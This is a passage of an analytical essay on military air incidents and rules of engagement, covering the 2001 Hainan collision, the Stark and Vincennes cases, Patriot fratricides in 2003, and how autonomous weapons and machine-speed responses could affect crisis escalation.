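On 1 April 2001, two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted an American EP-3, a four-engine propeller plane with 24 people aboard, on a reconnaissance flight about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. No one had ordered an attack, and Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, called both such flights and such interceptions routine. On its third pass, one fighter hit the EP-3's left outer propeller and crashed into the sea. Its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 dropped at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control, and they landed on Hainan without permission 26 minutes after the collision.

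China said the EP-3 had veered into an F-8 fighter flying parallel to it, 400 meters away. The Congressional Research Service found this implausible, since a jet at that distance could easily have avoided a slow propeller plane. It thought the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, had misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the EP-3's crew. An F-8 is hard to control at the low speed needed to stay beside an EP-3.

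Chinese fighters had begun flying closer to American reconnaissance aircraft in the months before the April 2001 collision near Hainan. In April 2000 the Pentagon described them as keeping several kilometers away. From December 2000, it counted 44 interceptions off the Chinese coast, six of them within 30 feet and two within 10. On one flight Wang Wei, the Chinese pilot in the collision, held up a piece of paper showing his e-mail address.

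Beijing may have wanted closer interceptions because the United States had increased its flights to four or five a week. Alternatively, the unit on Hainan may have gradually begun flying closer without an order, much as the housing staff in Feldman's study changed their routines. The Pentagon reported dangerous passes to the south of China but not to the east, which suggests the practice began with the local unit. Either way, China's leaders knew about it because Washington had formally protested on 28 December, and they had three months to stop it before the collision.

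Information moved slowly after the collision. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, an American diplomat said that officials in Washington at first did not know the condition of the crew or the aircraft. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone in difficult moments. China announced the collision after about 13 hours and held the crew for 11 days.

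President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and an end to the flights. The American ambassador instead signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance, without accepting blame for the collision. The crew left the next day. The United States resumed reconnaissance off the Chinese coast on 7 May. According to an article posted by the National Security Archive, a Navy and NSA report completed three months after the collision showed that the secrets exposed to China were substantial, though not catastrophic.

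### The Global Hawk and the canceled strike

On 20 June 2019, after weeks of tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Shahla, Fattah and Talev (2019) reported that Iranian media said the drone was in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was in international airspace. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so a fairly small difference in position could determine which account was correct.

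President Trump called the shootdown "a very big mistake", then suggested that an Iranian general might have fired in error. Iranian commanders described it as a deliberate warning. One commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said his forces had spared a nearby American patrol plane carrying 35 people. Trump's explanation was probably wrong, but it was useful to him because an error by one general called for a milder response than an attack ordered by the Iranian government.

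That evening American forces prepared to hit Iranian radars and missile batteries. Trump wrote the next day that he had asked how many people would die, was told 150, and stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (The War Zone, *Here's Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran*). An official cited by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) said planes were already in the air. But in an interview reported by Fortune (2019), Trump spoke of the deaths that would have followed "after I said go ahead", as if he had not yet given the final order.

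In either version, Trump halted a large operation at very short notice, and the forces obeyed. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Like McNamara's order to stop the U-2 sampling flights in 1962, Trump's decision shows that leaders can stop a program even when they can't easily redesign it. Less reassuringly, Trump said he learned the expected death toll only at the end.

### Missiles over the Black Sea

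On 29 September 2022, two Russian Su-27 fighters shadowed an unarmed British RC-135 in international airspace near Crimea. The British crew was following a route declared in advance, according to King's College London. One of the fighters released a missile during the encounter, which lasted about 90 minutes.

Three weeks after a Russian jet fired a missile near a British plane, British defense secretary Ben Wallace told Parliament about the incident, AFP's *Russian jet fired missile near British plane in 'malfunction'* (2022) reported. Wallace had contacted his Russian counterpart, and Britain had paused its patrols until it received an answer. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, which Wallace accepted, and Britain resumed the patrols with fighter escorts.

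A year later BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023) gave a different account, based on three Western defense sources who knew of intercepted Russian communications. A ground controller had said something to the effect of "you have the target", as Forces News reported it. One pilot took this as permission to attack and fired a missile, which missed. The other pilot did not think they had permission and swore at him. The first pilot then released a second missile, which fell away from the wing.

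The phrase could mean that the pilot's radar had found the British plane, or that the plane was now his to destroy. A strict code of words exists to prevent this confusion. By the BBC's account, a loose routine caused the incident. The second pilot's objection shows that the same words did not force anyone to fire.

This evidence is weaker than the 1983 tapes because the sources are anonymous and paraphrased the Russian without publishing a recording. But the RC-135 had intercepted the conversation, so British officials probably knew about it when Wallace spoke. If so, they accepted an explanation they had reason to doubt. Calling the incident a malfunction meant that no retaliation was required, and it let Moscow avoid admitting that a pilot had tried to kill up to 30 people. It also left the public with a false idea of what had gone wrong.

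### Incursions and shoot-down rules since 2025

*China's air and maritime coercion*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the risk of another collision between Chinese forces and a foreign ship or military plane "high and rising". In February 2025, according to the Australian government, a Chinese fighter released flares within about 30 meters of an Australian patrol plane over the South China Sea. A flare in an engine could have brought down the patrol plane, whatever the Chinese pilot intended.

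In Europe the intruders are now often drones. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus blamed electronic jamming for sending drones off course, but Polish leaders thought there were too many for it to be an accident. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies and did not strike back at Russia.

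Ten days later, Estonia reported that three Russian MiG-31 fighters had spent twelve minutes in its airspace. Italian F-35s took off to intercept them, and nobody fired. Russia denied that its planes had left international airspace.

Some politicians wanted NATO to shoot down any intruder. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said instead that commanders would decide in real time, based on what they knew about the threat. The rules for drones became looser. Lithuania's parliament, for example, gave its army wider authority that September to shoot them down. A Soviet-style border rule is clear and may deter intruders, but it makes no exception for a lost crew. Rutte's approach allows for error but requires a commander to make a hard judgment in a few minutes.

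### Whether uncrewed aircraft lower the stakes

A government should find it easier to hold back after losing an uncrewed aircraft, because the shootdown kills no crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) points to two incidents on the Turkish border in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

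Lin-Greenberg tested the idea by running a wargame seven times, with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and the players were assigned at random.

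| Response or concern | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken the enemy's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a desire to punish | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Only the three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes; the other four did not. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from seven games, but a survey experiment with military officers had similar results.

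The reasons the teams gave fit the theory less well. Lin-Greenberg had expected players who lost a drone to care less about their country's reputation, but three of those four teams worried about looking weak. The groups differed in their desire to damage or punish Katunia.

The game also varied two things at once, because the loss of the crewed plane included four deaths, so its results don't indicate how the teams would have reacted if the crew had parachuted to safety. Real governments have sometimes been calmer than the players. Kennedy held back his reprisal after a missile killed Major Anderson in 1962. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. But after the United States lost an uncrewed Global Hawk in 2019, it came within minutes, by Trump's account, of a strike that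 might have killed 150 people. Although the drone had cost $130 million, Trump attributed his restraint to the absence of a crew, which supports Lin-Greenberg's mechanism but also shows that such restraint can come late.

Some of the milder responses in the wargame would also have created new risks. One team that lost a drone planned to send fighters to escort the next one, which would put pilots back within range of the same missiles. The team also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Another team raised the alert posture of American forces in the region and flew another reconnaissance mission to show resolve.

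Drones may also make encounters more common. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that leaders are readier to start a confrontation when they are not risking their own people, so incidents become more frequent but usually less intense. If a drone flight were half as likely as a crewed one to lead to serious fighting, but a government flew three times as many missions, the total risk would rise by half. No one has measured either number, so the wargames cannot show whether a border patrolled by drones is safer overall.

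The advantage also depends on the other side knowing that the aircraft has no one aboard. A radar operator who sees an unexplained track may not know this, so a looser rule for shooting at drones is safe only if identification, the second step of the drill, works better than it did over Sakhalin.

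## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: rules of engagement in the Persian Gulf

A warship has the same trouble identifying aircraft as a coastal air-defense unit, and it is also the likely target. Two American ships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. On 17 May 1987, the frigate *Stark* held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and missiles from the jet killed 37 of its sailors. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

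Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were attacking ships to cripple each other's oil trade. The United States was officially neutral but regarded Iran as the main threat. Bouchard writes that Iraqi pilots fired Exocet missiles at whatever appeared on their radar without checking whose ship it was. In the nine months before the attack on the *Stark*, they flew more than 330 missions and hit 40 ships.

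### The rules in May 1987

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on the *Stark*, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with most of his opinions blacked out. Sharp quotes the orders then in force. Like the 2005 standing rules, they made a captain responsible for defending the ship and allowed firing first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. They also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

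The crew first had to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions. If it did not answer and kept coming, they had to warn it that it was in danger, and then do something more to get its attention. In February a briefer had told the *Stark*'s officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

### Eleven minutes on the *Stark*

The times below are local and come from Sharp's report and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

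- 8:58 p.m.: The ship's radar picks up an Iraqi Mirage about 70 miles away. Captain Glenn Brindel, who knew that the jet was coming, has just gone to his cabin. Nobody tells him.
- 9:02: Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who is running the combat information center, hears that the jet will pass within four miles. Its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds.
- 9:03: With the jet 43 miles away, an operator asks permission to send the standard warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait."
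- 9:05: The jet turns toward the ship, 32.5 miles away. Nobody in the center notices.
- 9:07: The pilot fires an Exocet from 22.5 miles. Moncrief sees the turn on radar and has an officer call Brindel's cabin, but gets no reply.
- 9:08: The pilot fires again. The ship makes its first radio call, asking the aircraft to identify itself.
- 9:09: The first missile hits and spreads burning fuel without exploding. The second explodes 20 to 30 seconds later.

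The *Stark* never fired a weapon. Its automatic anti-missile gun stayed on standby. The second-in-command had come to discuss administrative matters and was sitting at the weapons control console when another officer needed it.

Sharp concluded that the rules had been sufficient for the *Stark* to warn the jet and defend itself without being hit first. The destroyer *Coontz* had shown this three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, even though he never turned toward the ship.

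The *Stark*'s crew had the same authority, but authority "does not equal expectation," as the U.S. Naval Institute article puts it. Commanders in the Gulf worried more about mines and about the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly plane. Iraqi jets flew past American ships every day, so the men on watch assumed this one would too and got ready to collect data for the routine report they would have to file.

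The problem may also be older than these rules. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *There Are No Benign Operations* groups the *Stark* with American ships attacked in 1807 and 1937, whose crews also defended themselves late or inadequately during routine peacetime missions.

Iraq accepted responsibility for the attack on the Stark and called it unintentional. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Iraqi pilot was sure the ship was inside a war zone declared by Iran, but American tracking data put it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside. Bouchard found no decoupling in this case. American commanders had good intelligence and knew the jet was Iraqi. Without that intelligence, he thought, they would probably have suspected Iran, and the president might have ordered retaliation against the wrong country.

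### How the rules changed

Although Sharp had found the rules adequate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised them. Ships had to send warnings and take defensive measures at longer ranges, and the Chiefs stressed that crews must treat every approaching aircraft as potentially hostile. Admiral William Crowe, their chairman, later wrote that the new rules "clarified" captains' authority and emphasized that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. In September 1987 the United States also told airlines and governments that aircraft over the Gulf should monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves.

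The full text of the rules is still secret, so it is hard to tell how much the wording changed. Under the old orders, captains were already not supposed to wait for a first attack before firing. The clearest differences were the longer distances and the message to captains about which mistake to avoid. Bouchard reports that some Iraqi planes later veered away only seconds before American ships would have shot them down.

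### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

By July 1988 the main danger came from Iran. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the cruiser *Vincennes*. The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* closed in and opened fire on the gunboats at 10:13 a.m., Iranian time.

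Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

- 10:17: Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* detects it 47 miles away, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy".
- 10:19: The ship sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency. Warnings on the civilian frequency begin a minute later.
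- 10:20: An operator reports a signal associated with Iranian F-14s. One of the ship's two main guns jams.
- 10:21: The ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commands American forces in the Gulf, agrees but wants a warning first. An officer jumps up and says that it may be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to show that he has heard.
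- 10:22: The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark. Rogers holds fire.
- 10:23: A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to shoot.
- 10:24: Two missiles leave the ship when the airliner is 10 miles away, and hit it at 8 miles.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for under four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Less's approval added little protection because he had no usable live link to the ship's data and could not check what its crew told him.

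### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many targets at once and guides missiles to them. The data Aegis recorded on tape did not match the crew's reports on nearly every point that made the airliner look dangerous.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way to 13,500 feet | Descending, to 7,800 feet in some accounts |
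| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a type that any aircraft can send | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Moving into an attack position |

Fogarty had a fairly good explanation for the military code. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left another piece of equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds, and it probably picked up the code from a military plane on the ground there.

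The altitude reports are harder to explain. The petty officer may have confused altitude with range, or misread his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell toward the sea.

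The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. His air-defense officer had a smaller display that did, but he did not look at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men making the reports. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Fogarty had blamed the operators, not Aegis. Crowe, however, recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could see the vital information in one place.

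Crowe's first public account had also been wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the plane was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

### Whether the errors mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the wider region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe doubted that any of the errors was critical. He argued that if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

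Crowe's defense of the crew is also a serious criticism of the procedure. If he was right, a crew that read every display correctly could still have shot down the airliner, because it came from a suspect airport, flew toward the ship and did not answer the radio.

Fogarty thought the pilot didn't answer the warnings because he was probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Some of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14" and would hardly have caught an airline pilot's attention anyway.

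Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, and recommended neither changing them nor punishing anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defense officer, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a diplomat recalls a view he could not express in public, that the Americans had not expected a passenger plane and "were probably not prudent enough before shooting."

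### Firing too late and firing too readily

An invented example shows the choice behind both disasters. Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach a ship and 2 are hostile. Under a cautious rule, the crew stops half of the attackers and hits 0.1 percent of the innocent aircraft. Under an eager rule, it stops 95 percent of the attackers and hits 1 percent of the innocent aircraft.

| | Cautious rule | Eager rule |
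|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped, out of 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Innocent aircraft hit, out of 998 | About 1 | About 10 |

Under the eager rule, a ship shoots down about ten more innocent aircraft for each additional attacker it stops. If every attacker that gets through kills 37 people and every innocent aircraft shot down carries 290, about 330 people die under the cautious rule and about 2,900 under the eager one.

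If 200 of the 1,000 aircraft are hostile, as might happen in open war, the cautious rule leads to about 3,900 deaths and the eager one to about 2,700. The better rule therefore depends on how many aircraft are hostile, which a captain can only guess.

Rewording the rule does not remove this trade-off. Rules can only specify which signs a captain should act on, and an aircraft that flies straight at the ship without answering the radio could be a fighter or an airliner with a busy crew. A stricter standard for hostile intent protects more airliners but lets more attackers through. Waiting for better evidence also gives an attacker time to fire. Rogers waited until the aircraft was 10 miles away, but the Mirage had fired its first missile at the *Stark* from more than twice that distance.

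Better information can reduce both errors. Fogarty thought the only sure way to recognize an airliner was to have another aircraft look at it, but the Navy did not have enough planes for this. He also wanted warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, so that pilots would know which plane was being warned. Warnings also carry some risk. In June 1988 the frigate *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

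Investigators can see the error that caused a disaster, but they cannot count the opposite errors that the same rule prevented. The attack on the *Stark* killed 37 sailors and led to an order to act sooner, and Fogarty listed "the *Stark* incident" among the main reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. The *Vincennes* shootdown created pressure for more caution, though the Navy responded with training and equipment more than with new rules. For example, Fogarty proposed that some target drones in missile exercises imitate airliners.

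Crews' experience was a poor guide to the risk of shooting down an airliner. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. An officer could easily conclude that any aircraft worth challenging was military. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area every week, so even a very small error rate could eventually kill a planeload of passengers.

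### The case against the captain

Another explanation blames Rogers rather than the rules. According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, some analysts faulted his "overly aggressive attitude", while others pointed to wider problems and miscommunication on board. Iran's government maintains that the United States provoked Iranian forces and then recklessly shot down the plane.

The best evidence for blaming Rogers comes from the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away. Its captain watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was not using a fighter's radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as an airliner. However, the plane was not heading for the *Sides*, which, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not fighting gunboats.

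Rogers's handling of the aircraft does not look especially aggressive. His air-defense officer urged him to fire at 20 miles, but he waited. The decision to close with the gunboats is easier to criticize, because that fight took attention he needed for the airliner. Before he approved the attack, Less asked whether the boats were leaving, and the *Vincennes* crew replied that the boats were approaching.

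Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-defense officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced man coordinating the air picture. Crist thought this had removed a check on false reports, although Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen it.

A different captain might well have spared Flight 655, just as the *Coontz*'s crew might have saved the *Stark*. The rules allowed either decision. But the captain of the *Sides* relied partly on the fact that earlier flights had been harmless, and Moncrief had assumed the same pattern would hold when he told his operator to wait.

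## Automated air defense and autonomous weapons as fixed routines

On the *Vincennes*, people read the displays and decided what the approaching aircraft was. In the Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, software carries out much of the identification procedure. It compares each radar track with stored criteria for hostile missiles and aircraft, then puts a label on the operator's screen.

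In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s antimissile system designed to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower atmosphere, which is full of friendly aircraft, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each shot, and the Army continued to rely on automatic mode afterward.

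During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic identification query and got no answer, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired at the aircraft.

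They had complied with their rules of engagement. The British board of inquiry blamed a combination of other things:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without it, but no reason to think they needed it.
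- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognizing false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had followed procedure, but attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment.

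### The American F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own radar and found an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

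Central Command's summary gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and each crew's report made the others more confident. The command center then ordered two missiles launched. However, in the summary as quoted by NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which may be the order Hawley describes.

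The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, which he considered unfair. Both statements could be true if commanders rejected the recommendation.

If Hawley is right, this is a clear case of a leader not knowing what a procedure would do. Commanders had added a human check to make automatic fire safer, but the officer responsible for the check either did not know or had forgotten that "ready" now meant "fire".

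### How well Patriot performed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board counted eight successes as certain and one as probable. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

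Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but there were so few real targets that almost a fifth of its shots were mistakes. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control.

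Hawley doubted that this would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general had asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's inquiry criticized training based on "rote drills". A crew that has learned only to confirm what the screen shows is part of the routine and does little to check it.

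### RAND's wargame

In 2003 the automated weapons were all on one side. Evidence about a crisis in which both sides have them comes mostly from wargames. RAND, an American research organization, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the scenario, as Wong described it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. Everyone has autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they sometimes changed that level to show resolve.

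An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan lists the main moves:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States responds with a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI system that supports command decisions. The carrier is not very modern, so this has little effect.
2. Japan and the United States hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous settings. China just watches.
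3. Following its AI system's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans are baffled, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These are the first deaths.
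7. China fires missiles at both fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw. China declares victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. The reasoning is that machines can act before a person has time to judge whether a step is wise, and the other side then responds to something nobody deliberately chose. But RAND's list of moves does not show where this happened. It puts more weight on the AI system's baffling choices and on China's willingness to attack uncrewed vehicles. Japan and the United States, which had mostly kept humans in charge of decisions, took the first step that killed people.

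One game cannot show whether machine speed caused the escalation. No second group played the same crisis with ordinary forces, so it might have escalated anyway, and other players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. Larger experiments are possible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, though its purpose was to compare them with language models.

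Players may also be more cautious than RAND's scenario assumes. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of taking part in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The players, acting as Chinese leaders, could turn on an AI system to coordinate their ships' defenses. Every group required a human to give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. The system still malfunctioned and killed Americans, but the organizers had scripted this, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is.

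### Why an autonomous weapon resembles a procedure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can therefore look like a standard operating procedure in its most extreme form, with nobody left to depart from it. (This applies best to weapons whose rules somebody wrote out; trained models are harder to describe this way.)

People who carry out procedures sometimes refuse, hesitate or improvise. Arkhipov is said to have calmed his captain aboard B-59, and in 2022 one Russian pilot swore at another for firing on a British plane. A designer can program exceptions into a weapon, but only for situations someone has anticipated. Nobody had programmed Patriot's computers to allow for a friendly jet with a dead transponder descending toward a battery at the angle of a missile.

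Copies of the same software are even more likely than crews trained from one manual to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each battery mislabels a certain kind of flight 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, two batteries will both mislabel the same flight only 1 time in 10,000, so a second report is strong confirmation. If they apply identical criteria to nearly identical radar data, they will both be wrong almost 1 time in 100, and the second report adds very little confirmation. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, the agreement between batteries convinced everyone.

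The other similarity is speed, since leaders already struggle to follow what their forces are doing. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that military action could start to move faster than political decisions and leave no time for diplomacy. He also worries that a machine built to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack, when the enemy meant it as restraint. CNAS (2021), a Washington research center, adds that leaders who hand operations to machines might find it harder to end a war.

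### Where the comparison breaks down

Software is easier to test than a crew, and an army can in principle correct it in every unit at once. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado without retraining thousands of soldiers. Commanders can also withdraw a weapon quickly. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defense, and they did not launch again during the war.

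The Army made poor use of these advantages. Hawley had warned it about automatic mode in 1992, and operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incidents. Afterward the Army changed its training and added oversight of decisions to fire, but similar errors appeared when a test departed from its script. Organizations still have to act on the faults that tests reveal, and much of Allison's argument is about why they are slow to do so.

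Quick changes can also be dangerous. Within days, commanders made a sensible correction by ordering launchers onto standby, but that order led to the misunderstanding that killed White. Recalling a weapon also requires a working radio link. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan because they can finish a mission where jamming makes communication impossible. A president could not call such a weapon back the way Trump stopped the strike on Iran in 2019.

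Automation has the advantage of removing errors caused by panic. The Aegis data contained none of the *Vincennes* crew's errors. But if Crowe was right that those errors were not critical, a machine following the same rule might also have shot down the airliner.

A rigid rule can even make a crisis safer by removing doubt about what will happen. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines an uncrewed naval blockade programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. He finds the blockade most stable when the other side knows what the weapons' owner intends and the weapons reliably do it. The other side then cannot hope that a captain will decide not to fire.

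Those conditions are hard to meet, as the Cuban blockade shows. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has imagined Kennedy programming that blockade to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run it. Such a blockade might have fired on the tanker *Bucharest*, which Kennedy chose to let through. The other side may also never learn of the rule, just as Soviet submarine crews apparently never learned of the Navy's signals.

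### Two rules at machine speed

Bendor and Hammond's point that simple rules can interact unpredictably also applies to machines, whose speed changes the result. Suppose two fleets face each other, and in each exchange both sides observe the other's last move and respond according to a fixed rule. An exchange takes 10 minutes if an officer on each side has to check the response, but 2 seconds if software responds alone.

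In 15 minutes, the fleets with human checks complete one exchange and are halfway through the next. The automated fleets complete 450, since 15 minutes is 900 seconds. Now suppose that the level of force starts at 1 and that each exchange changes it by 1 percent:

| After 15 minutes | With a 10-minute human check | With a 2-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges completed | 1 | 450 |
| Level of force if each exchange adds 1 percent | 1.01 | About 88 |
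| Level of force if each exchange removes 1 percent | 0.99 | About 0.01 |

Officers checking every step would take 75 hours to reach 450 exchanges, so their governments would have three days to notice the trend. With software alone, the force involved is already 88 times as great by the time a president hears about the first move 15 minutes later.

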